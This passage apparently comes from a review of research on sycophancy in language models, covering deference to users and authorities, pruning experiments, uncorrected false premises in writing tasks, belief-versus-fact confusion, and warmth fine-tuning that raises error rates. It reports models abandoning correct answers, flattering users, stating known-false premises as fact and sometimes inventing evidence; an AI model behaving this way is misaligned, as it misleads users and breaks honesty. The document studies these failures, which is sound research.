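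Next, the researchers described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose.

In another test, the user and a more trustworthy source each backed a different wrong answer. The test was also run with the two answers swapped, so that neither side always had the more attractive one. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that agreed only to please the user should have sided with the user more often.

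Models are similarly sensitive to authority when they assess medical claims. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a HealthManagement.org report on a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes tests that presented false claims with various fallacious arguments. Most kinds of fallacy made models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to.

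The private-grader test checked more directly whether the model was seeking the user's approval. In one condition, the instructions told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never read or infer it. Both sets of instructions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

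A model that ignored the instructions would produce the same result, so Shapira and colleagues included a decision in which the best choice depended on who would receive the response. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4 points. In other versions SAFE was always better, to catch models that automatically chose RELAY whenever the user could see the response. These checks, along with direct questions about who would receive the output, confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it.

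The private-grader test is good evidence against the idea that a model calculates, in the moment, what will please its reader. It is weaker evidence against the approval account as a whole, because training on ratings could leave a habit of agreement that operates whether or not anybody is watching.

### What models do before and after post-training

Base models offer a cleaner test of where the behaviour comes from because they haven't yet been trained on ratings of their answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compared 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. It defined a claim's push as how much the claim reduced the log-odds lead of the model's own answer over the claimed option. The model can switch to the claimed option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

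Bayes' rule implies that the same claim should produce the same push however large the lead is. The models came fairly close. Within each model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. Base models also ranked sources in much the same order as the assistants trained from them. Ten pairs of claims, such as a professor's and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, were compared in each model family on four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. For claims that accompany the question, then, the tendency to weigh sources comes from pretraining, which fits the evidence account.

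When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, post-trained models switched to B on 12–52% of the questions they knew. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, they switched on 61–100%. The evidence was the same in both settings, so weighing evidence can't explain the difference. In most of the model families, holding an answer firmly also no longer gave much protection once the model had answered, and OLMo-2 gave up every one of its most firmly held answers. Only the finished Qwen2.5 assistant was still clearly more resistant when it held its answer firmly.

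Base models mostly kept their answers when the user only expressed doubt, whereas the post-trained versions abandoned theirs more often. This suggests that post-training is responsible, but not necessarily the use of human ratings. In the Tülu-3 family, the version that abandoned its answers most had been through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Later training on preferences reduced the problem. Perhaps the assistants in the example conversations often apologise and revise their answers, and rarely keep them when challenged.

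### Resisting false claims and accepting corrections

A model that never changed its answers under pushback would have a suppression rate of zero but would be a poor assistant. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested questions that a model had first answered wrongly, with the user or a trustworthy source giving the correct answer. They averaged over equal numbers of initially right and initially wrong answers, so the following figures are adoption rates rather than suppression rates.

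Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the source was described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Because the description raised Opus's rate by only six points, Opus is, by this measure, less likely to adopt suggestions in general rather than better at telling good evidence from bad.

Comparisons between models can mislead, because one model may be less likely than another to change its answers in general. The researchers therefore tested each model with added system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. These prompts made the models less likely to follow other sources too, even though the prompts did not mention them. The reductions in following users and in following other sources correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and at 0.90 in open models, where the researchers also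 adjusted internal activations.

Such warnings can also make small models less accurate on questions that contain no user claim. One of the prompts told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. It cut the share of answers that flipped under user influence from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 57.0% to 35.9% and on trivia questions from 62.4% to 37.2%.

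Raw counts of lost and corrected answers can misrepresent this trade-off. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) challenged four models' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. Gemini 2.0 Pro looks worst by raw counts, with 43 correct answers abandoned and only 10 wrong ones corrected, because it had more correct answers to lose. Its final score implies that it started with 205 right and 32 wrong, so it lost 21% of its correct answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o lost 41 of its 166 correct answers and corrected 18 of its 71 wrong ones, about 25% in each case.

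### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A model could become more resistant to both users and sources even if the two kinds of resistance rely on different mechanisms. To test whether they share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checked what else changed.

They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given way to a user's wrong suggestion or expression of doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss, a number that increases as the sycophantic answer becomes less likely:

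predicted change in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

If w is 0.02 and the slope is −3, the predicted change is +0.06, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer slightly less likely. The researchers averaged this predicted change over the 512 examples to get each weight's first score. A second score measured how much each weight mattered, in either direction, to neutral factual questions and ordinary instructions. The researchers protected the weights with the highest second scores, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest first scores, about one in ten million of those eligible for removal.

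| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by user influence | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Log-odds shift toward a user's wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Log-odds shift toward a reliable source's correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| MMLU accuracy | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |

As a control, the team zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network. This left the flip rates almost unchanged, at 57.4% in Llama and 50.8% in Qwen. The team also checked whether pruning had damaged the models' general ability to learn from a prompt, by having them work out the meaning of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar" from a few worked examples. After pruning, Llama's accuracy hardly changed and Qwen's rose slightly.

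Although the selection of what to prune used no examples of reliable sources, pruning also made the models less responsive to such sources, even when the source was right and the model was wrong. The tradeoff was particularly bad in Llama, where pruning reduced movement toward valid corrections by 53% but movement toward users' false claims by only 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively.

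The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, about the most one could expect. Weights selected for plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less.

This is the best evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism, at least in small models. The shared weights might help the model judge evidence, or they might only help it adopt whichever answer a sentence endorses, much as the opinion heads seem to point to the option the user named. The prompts for users and sources had very similar wording, so the second mechanism would also appear in both sets.

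### Pressure that adds no evidence

Repetition is another way to tell the accounts apart. When one person says the same thing twice, the second statement adds no evidence, because the person would probably repeat it whether it was true or false. A model that treated each repetition as a new witness would change its answer quickly. In the Bayesian example, two independent sources with 60% accuracy have a combined ratio of 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25, which is enough to overturn a lead of 18 to 1.

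Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes an experiment that Rodriguez and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. They sent 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", to seven models from 2025 or earlier, repeating each statement 50 times in a row within one conversation. The share of each model's 5,000 responses that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the second-highest rate, at 3.1%, and the others stayed below 1.5%. These rates slightly overstate how often the models affirmed falsehoods, because a response that rejected the statement but introduced another serious error also counted as an affirmation.

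Most of the models therefore didn't treat repetition as fresh evidence. The exception, GPT-3.5, affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, so it changed its response to at least 15. A model that counted every repetition as new evidence would have changed much faster. The approval account fits slightly better, since a user who says the same thing fifty times plainly wants agreement. But under that account the model should give in and keep agreeing, and in some conversations GPT-3.5 went back and forth. Repetition may have brought the two responses close to equal probability, so that random sampling decided each turn. The growing length of the conversation may also have contributed.

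The models usually kept their knowledge under pressure. Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, the University of Arizona's account of the work, reports that four models corrected all of their own false affirmations when the researchers presented them in a new conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four to correct. In a second test, which used 33 increasingly hostile prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but much of that result came from sarcastic replies that could not be interpreted reliably.

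The first objection to an answer may have more effect than later ones. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, reports that in tests by UNESCO and University College London, 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, most of them at the first objection. We would expect this if models treated an objection as evidence the first time but not when it was repeated, though a general tendency to back down would produce the same pattern.

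Other forms of pressure are harder to describe as evidence. A user who says "I really want the answer to be B" gives the model no information about whether B is true. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, such wishes flipped 57.7% of Llama's answers, about as many as stated beliefs and doubts did. In Qwen they flipped 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for beliefs and doubts. A tendency to please users would explain this, as would a tendency to follow instructions, since one version of the wish was a direct request to let the answer be B.

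Approval does not fully explain why models give weight to unsupported claims. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is true whatever the answer is and expresses no opinion. On MMLU, it shifted answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B, and sometimes just as much. Much of what looks like deference in small models may be priming, in which mentioning an answer makes the model more likely to choose it.

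### Flattery and moral support

Sycophancy also includes praising weak work and validating a user's feelings or conduct. Researchers call excessive validation social sycophancy. The evidence account explains little of this behavior, because there may be no factual answer to revise. The approval account explains it more naturally, since people enjoy praise and may rate it highly. But if a single learned tendency to seek approval caused both flattery and false agreement, weakening one should probably weaken the other.

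Shapira and colleagues tried this with their pruned models and found no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, pruning lowered the average score on open-ended questions from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen. A measure of overly positive feedback on users' work hardly changed in Llama and rose from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Under pressure from the user, Llama reversed its moral judgment of a dispute in 33% of cases before pruning and 28% after. Changes this small are weak evidence, since removing random weights raised Llama's feedback score by five points.

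The failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are entirely separate, because pruning removed only part of the factual effect and may have missed components that both behaviours use. The failure does fit Jain and colleagues' finding that similar-looking agreement can have different internal representations. Approval may explain why training rewards all these behaviours, even if the network learns each one separately.

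## False premises that go uncorrected inside ordinary requests

A user who says "I think the answer is B" puts the claim next to a question about whether it is right. Many false claims reach a model less openly. Someone who asks how far to live from 5G masts to avoid radiation wants a distance, and a model can supply one without considering the premise. (The masts do emit radio waves. The false part is that people need to keep away from them.)

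Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, call such premises implicit misinformation. They collected false claims from chatbot conversations and social media, then used GPT-4 to write five kinds of query for each of 216 claims. One kind asked directly whether the claim was true. The others stated it as background, implied it (as the 5G question in the title does), wrapped it in a personal story, or added arguments in its favour. Models did worst when the query only implied the claim, passing on the misinformation in about 60% of those responses.

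Ignorance explains only part of why models reinforce false premises. Llama-3.1-70B answered 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about the claims correctly, yet it reinforced the false premise in 57% of responses to implicit queries. If both figures covered the same claims, the 18% it got wrong could account for at most 18 of those 57 points, so it would have reinforced at least 39/82, or about 47%, of the claims it knew to be false. This bound is rough because the multiple-choice questions also covered true claims. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, reinforced the premise in 25.8% of responses, though all of these models are now old.

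In three open models, the less certain the model was about a claim when asked directly, the worse it handled the same claim as a premise, with correlations of about −0.5.

Mentioning a false claim in passing doesn't seem to make it especially persuasive to a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) worded false claims in 19 ways, then asked 18 small and mid-sized models direct yes-or-no questions about them. They tested each model only on facts it knew. Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, but background mentions, such as "London, the capital of France, contains Buckingham Palace", were not. A background claim may therefore cause problems mainly when nobody asks about it directly.

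Reasoning before answering helps a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but six models with reasoning still left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged. When the query demanded a supporting article, the range was 37–70%. Some of these failures occur because the model is following the user's request for a one-sided text.

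The team also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim. The reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty in 57% of cases, and in 43% the models used evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12% of the responses contained invented evidence, nearly always in reply to a request for a piece of writing.

### How routine task wording reduces correction

*Knowing but Not Correcting*, by Chen and colleagues, isolates the effect of the task. It introduces the term "factual strictness" for how well a model keeps to the facts when the context encourages it to depart from them. Even the study's neutral prompts assume the false claim. One simply asks for a description of the Model S at its 2008 launch. The framed prompts include up to three additions: a background ("I'm a grad student"), an output specification such as a format or word limit, and a scope instruction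 that discourages extra commentary.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated the 300 premises, and the researchers reviewed each one. The errors included wrong dates, misattributed achievements and events that never happened.

| Model | Premises corrected without the task | Suppression rate over up to ten framed versions | Premises stated as fact when one request combined all components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
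| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

The last column, which covers a single request, gives a different ranking. GPT-5.1 has the highest suppression rate over repeated attempts, but it accepts a false premise in a single request half as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 does.

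The researchers also added the components one at a time. On average across six models, a user's background raised the share of premises stated as fact by only 0.4 points. A format requirement raised it by 3.3, a length limit by 8.9 and a mild scope instruction by 10.1. The length limit had nearly as large an effect as the scope instruction in this test, although Chen and colleagues call scope instructions the main driver.

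Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted more false premises under a 3,000-word limit than under a 50-word one, so a lack of room for corrections can't be the whole explanation. Removing the limit lowered their rates, from 39.5% to 14.7% for Gemini and from 42.3% to 29.7% for DeepSeek. Perhaps any word count leads the models to treat the request as a piece of writing to deliver.

Stronger scope instructions had much larger effects. With a mild instruction, GPT-5.1 stated 18.3% of the false premises as fact. The rate rose to 61% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and to 90% when the user ordered the model to state the claim as fact without caveats. It fell to 38% when the user also told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, probably because that wording resembles an attack that models learn to refuse.

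These instructions make it hard to tell suppression from obedience. A user who waives verification has told the model not to check, and one who forbids caveats has ruled out an open correction. The mild version is better evidence of suppression because, like the Tesla request, it does not require the model to say something false.

Some of the premises also test something other than knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68.4% of fictional product versions in at least one framed request, the highest rate for any type of premise, compared with 28.2% of misattributed achievements. A model has no contrary fact to suppress about an unfamiliar version number, so when it questions one, it may only be failing to recognise it.

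### Where the correction disappears

To explain the effect, Chen and colleagues examined 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. They conclude that the model still detects the error, but the task draws attention away from the claim as the model generates its reply.

The evidence for the first part is weaker than it looks. The model's internal vectors at the words of the false claim were almost identical in the two settings, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). But this kind of model processes text from left to right, so instructions that follow the claim cannot affect those vectors, and in the Tesla request both the format and the scope instructions came after the claim. Claims that the model assigned a low probability in one setting also had a low probability in the other, but improbable text need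 not be false. The clearest evidence that the model has the fact is that it corrects the false claim in the bare request.

At the last position in the prompt, the vectors for the two settings overlapped in layers 3 to 7 and separated in layers 11 to 23. The researchers interpret this separation as the model settling on compliance. But every prompt in one setting contained task instructions and none in the other did, which alone might explain the separation. Framed requests in which the model did correct the false premise would have been a useful control.

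Adding the task also changed how strongly the last position attended to the claim. In early layers, attention was about 0.6 times as strong as without the task. In later layers, it was 2 to 2.3 times as strong, but by then, according to the researchers, the model was already set to comply.

They tested this account by intervening. For 30 separate pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average vector with the task from the average vector without it, then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a correction direction. They added this direction at layer 11 while the model wrote its reply:

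new vector = old vector + 10 × correction direction

Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the 134 premises, up from none, although this figure includes replies that only expressed doubt. In a smaller test, the correction rate was 50% with the learned direction and 10% with a random one. Using the learned direction also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions from 77.6% to 61.0%. The direction is the difference between prompts without a task and prompts with one, so it may work partly by weakening the model's response to the task.

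A second method amplifies the claim by finding the words that gain the most attention between early and late layers and adding their average vector at the last layer. This raised the correction rate to 32.8% in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 39.6% to 50.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. With this method, Qwen corrected 43.0% of wrong details but only 14.5% of invented events, perhaps because the model has no true version of an invented event in memory to conflict with the claim.

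Telling the model to check facts before starting the task achieved 20.5% in Qwen and nothing in Llama. Guo and colleagues had moderate success with a prompt that first classified whether a query contained misinformation, then warned the model if it did. GPT-4 improved by 13.4% with these warnings and by 15.7% with web search results, but more than half of the responses in their tests remained poor. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak verification of premises makes ordinary question answering worse.

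### Whether readers take in a correction

A correction helps only if the reader takes it in. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements drawn from exam questions in five languages. The user was either a student who wanted search terms or a professor who wanted papers on the topic. The models pushed back in 65.3% of responses, but typically fewer than half of those corrections said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest hedged, for instance by calling the statement an oversimplification.

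Across all responses, 29.4% combined pushback with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 60.1%. The responses averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

The researchers then recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of false statements from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response. The participants thought they were judging the quality of the model's suggestions and had to list three search terms they would use, so they were reading for practical help, much as a student would.

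Among English and German speakers, only outright refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even after refutation, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After hedged pushback, the figure was about 29% in both groups. Among Chinese speakers, belief changed significantly only after responses that affirmed the statement first and hedged later. The study does not explain this difference, and its Chinese participants were also more highly educated.

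These ratings measure belief, so they can't show whether a reader missed the correction or saw it and wasn't convinced. The statements were also technical, and paid participants may read differently from students preparing for an exam. Still, a benchmark that counts any pushback as a success will overstate how often a model corrects its users.

One remedy, from *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026), is to make the model begin its reply with "Wait a minute". In the *Pushback in a Haystack* experiments, models pushed back more often with this opening, and some challenged false statements in English as often as when the user asked directly whether the statements were true. But it also made models challenge some true statements.

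### When the user asks about a belief

Checking a premise can also be the wrong response. Suppose a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) put questions of this kind to 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. GPT-4o answered 98.2% correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

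Nature Asia's 2025 press release on the paper adds that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. It gives mental health care as a setting where this matters, since doctors often have to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them.

When the question was about someone else's belief, such as Mary's, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. They can evidently separate a belief from a fact, so the first-person wording must be part of the problem. Hardly anyone needs to ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, so a model might reasonably take the question as a request to check the claim.

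*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this "task confusion". Across nine models, an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. The figures that follow come from a later version of the work, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), which used ten open-weight models.

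They compared three added instructions that each reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. The averages below cover the wordings "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Added instruction | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Must fact-check | 37.2% |
| May fact-check | 56.8% |
| Must not fact-check | 80.7% |

All three instructions contained the reminder, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Accuracy on true beliefs also rose from 86.2% to 94.5% when the instruction ruled out fact-checking.

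The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample covering all the wordings tested, the models checked the claim in 42.9% of the reasoning texts. On false beliefs, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they checked the claim, compared with 75.8% when they didn't.

Accuracy also depended on the user's wording. It was 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones when the user wrote "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher on false claims when the user wrote "I seriously doubt". A model that fact-checks would be expected to show this reversal, because when a user doubts a false claim, checking the claim and reporting the user's attitude both favour answering yes.

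### Whether the two failures share a cause

A model sometimes writes a claim into an article even though it knows the claim is false. It also sometimes checks a claim when the user only wanted to know what they had said. Both failures would occur if checking depended on how the model reads the task, since a question about a claim seems to call for checking and a writing job doesn't. Sathyanathan and colleagues also suspect that the errors they found come from how models interpret a user's intent, but they did not test this.

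The best support comes from changing the instructions but not the claims. GPT-5.1 accepts far more false premises when the user says it doesn't need to check them, and Nguyen and Salim's models are far better at reporting false beliefs when told not to verify them.

Evidence from inside the models is more limited. Nguyen and Salim reduced attention from the model's answer to the claim, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on belief questions from 73.9% to 82.4% but hardly changed its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true. In the same model, Chen and colleagues got more corrections by amplifying the claim. These opposite interventions had opposite effects, as we would expect from a shared cause. But in the other nine models that Nguyen and Salim tested, reducing attention had little effect or made results slightly worse.

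Telling models not to check removed most of the errors about beliefs, but telling them to check restored only a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's missing corrections and none of Llama's. The instruction to check conflicted with the user's request for no extra commentary, which may explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, a misunderstanding about whether to check can't be the only reason models leave out corrections in writing tasks.

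A shared cause would also mean that models that check claims more readily should correct more false premises and misreport more user beliefs. Qwen3.5-9B partly fits this pattern. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, it was among the models whose pushback fell least when the user asked for resources instead of a verdict, and it acknowledged only 35% of false beliefs in Nguyen and Salim's test. The larger Qwen3.5-27B pushed back about as consistently but acknowledged 85%, so a model can do fairly well at both. A direct test would give one model the same claims to verify, to write about and to report as a user's belief, but none of these studies did this.

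## Emotional messages and warm-mannered models

A model can be less likely to correct a false claim during a writing task, and the same might be true when the user is distressed. People often soften the truth for a friend who is struggling, and a model trained on human conversation could learn to do the same.

Emotion can enter a conversation through a feeling the user expresses or through the model's warm manner, which comes from fine-tuning or a system prompt. Fine-tuning may damage a model's knowledge, so errors from a model fine-tuned to be warm aren't enough to show that it had the knowledge and didn't use it.

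### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues varied both the user's feelings and the model's warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to add empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on these replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more probable a reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". This score levelled off after two passes through the training data, so they tested the models at that point.

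The test had four parts. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the team reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The fourth part had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

The warm models made more errors on every task. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points. This is large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%.

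The researchers then added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model, or said how much depended on the answer. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, compared with the originals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 points |
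| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The gap between the warm and original models was 7.4 points when users expressed no feeling, and it widened by about 4.5 points when they expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion.

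The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points when the message contained neither a belief nor an emotion. Most of the increase to 12.1 points seems to come from the false belief, with emotion adding a little more. The figure for emotion is an average across sadness, happiness and anger, so it may understate the gap when a sad user is wrong.

None of these numbers is a suppression rate, because they are net differences in error rates between two models.

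### Controls for length, fine-tuning and lost ability

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

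The team also put the instructions to be warm in a system prompt, with no training. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training. But when the user stated a false belief, it fell by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably conclude that four of the five warm models were as capable and safe as the originals.

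These benchmarks miss the effect partly because they contain no sad users and no false beliefs for the model to contradict. But the warm models also made more errors on plain trivia questions, so that can't be the whole reason. The form of the answer probably matters too. MMLU answers are letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, and a warm manner has little influence on either. Conversational replies also vary in how firmly they state the answer and whether they contradict the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth training changes how models trade accuracy against other conversational aims, although they haven't identified which features of a task trigger the change.

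If they are right, the larger warm models still know the facts they get wrong. The MMLU results support this only indirectly, because MMLU contains different questions. A better check would be to ask the warm models the same trivia questions in both formats.

### The case against blaming warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from the training conversations themselves rather than their tone. Models trained on one kind of text often get worse at tasks that look different, a problem known as distribution shift. The training conversations, from a public collection called ShareGPT, are long exchanges on many subjects, whereas most benchmarks consist of single factual questions.

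Shi and colleagues prepared three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations to separate the effect of tone from the effect of training on the conversations themselves. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject, so that a mathematics question got a direct reply and a personal problem a warm one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters, separately on each version of the conversations. The models trained on the original replies provide a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked.

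Averaging the results for the three models gives the following accuracies:

| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these averages, warm replies lowered accuracy no more than the original replies did, but individual models varied more. On TriviaQA, warm replies lowered accuracy about four points more than the original replies did for Llama and Qwen, but nine points less for DeepSeek.

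Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the benchmarks, in some cases from the benchmarks' own training questions. Warm training on this set left TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA scores almost unchanged in Llama and DeepSeek. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because these models may not have become much warmer. On a benchmark of counselling replies, which scores empathy from 1 to 5, Llama rose from 3.47 to only 3.61, compared with 4.28 after warm training on ShareGPT. (Other measures of empathy showed clearer gains.)

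### What the challenge leaves standing

Distribution shift doesn't easily explain why the cold models kept or improved their accuracy, since they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues don't discuss this control in their main text. It isn't decisive, though, because learning to be direct and concise might improve accuracy enough to hide some damage from the conversations.

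The two teams also ran their controls on different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues trained only models of about 8 billion, using about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. We would expect the most general damage in small models with heavier training, and Llama-8B was the only warm model in the *Nature* study whose MMLU score fell. Both explanations could therefore be right, with distribution shift mattering more in small models and warmth in larger ones.

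The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and marked TriviaQA by exact match, which can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If warmth does most of its harm in free conversational replies, these tests would miss much of it, as MMLU did.

Some of the best evidence that tone matters comes from Shi and colleagues' prompting experiments, which involve no training and so no distribution shift from training. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the warm system prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects raised both scores, to 79.5% and 61.8%, so a long system prompt isn't harmful in itself. The warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on these tests by only one or two points. It also raised Llama's score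 on GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its reasoning.

The finding about sadness needs a different test, in which warm models receive emotional messages. Shi and colleagues built a dataset called EMOFACT for this. They took 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, without changing the question. One desperate example begins "I feel lost in a dark void". They tested Llama and DeepSeek, and versions trained on the smaller, task-aligned set.

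Emotional messages did not consistently hurt the warm versions more than the originals. On TriviaQA, for example, the original Llama lost four points and the warm Llama lost five, while the original DeepSeek lost four and the warm one lost one. This is some evidence that warm models are not especially vulnerable to emotional messages. But the researchers did not use the versions trained on warm ShareGPT replies, which are closest to those in the *Nature* study, and they did not add a false factual belief to each question. Their sycophancy questions come from surveys about philosophy, politics and AI research, so many have no agreed answer.

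The challenge therefore weakens the claim that warmth causes all the extra errors, especially in small models. For the larger models, the cold control still suggests that warmth is a cause. Nobody has yet repeated the sadness result under the same conditions with a neutral-tone control. Neither study shows that a warm model has to be inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

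### When the model responds to the distress

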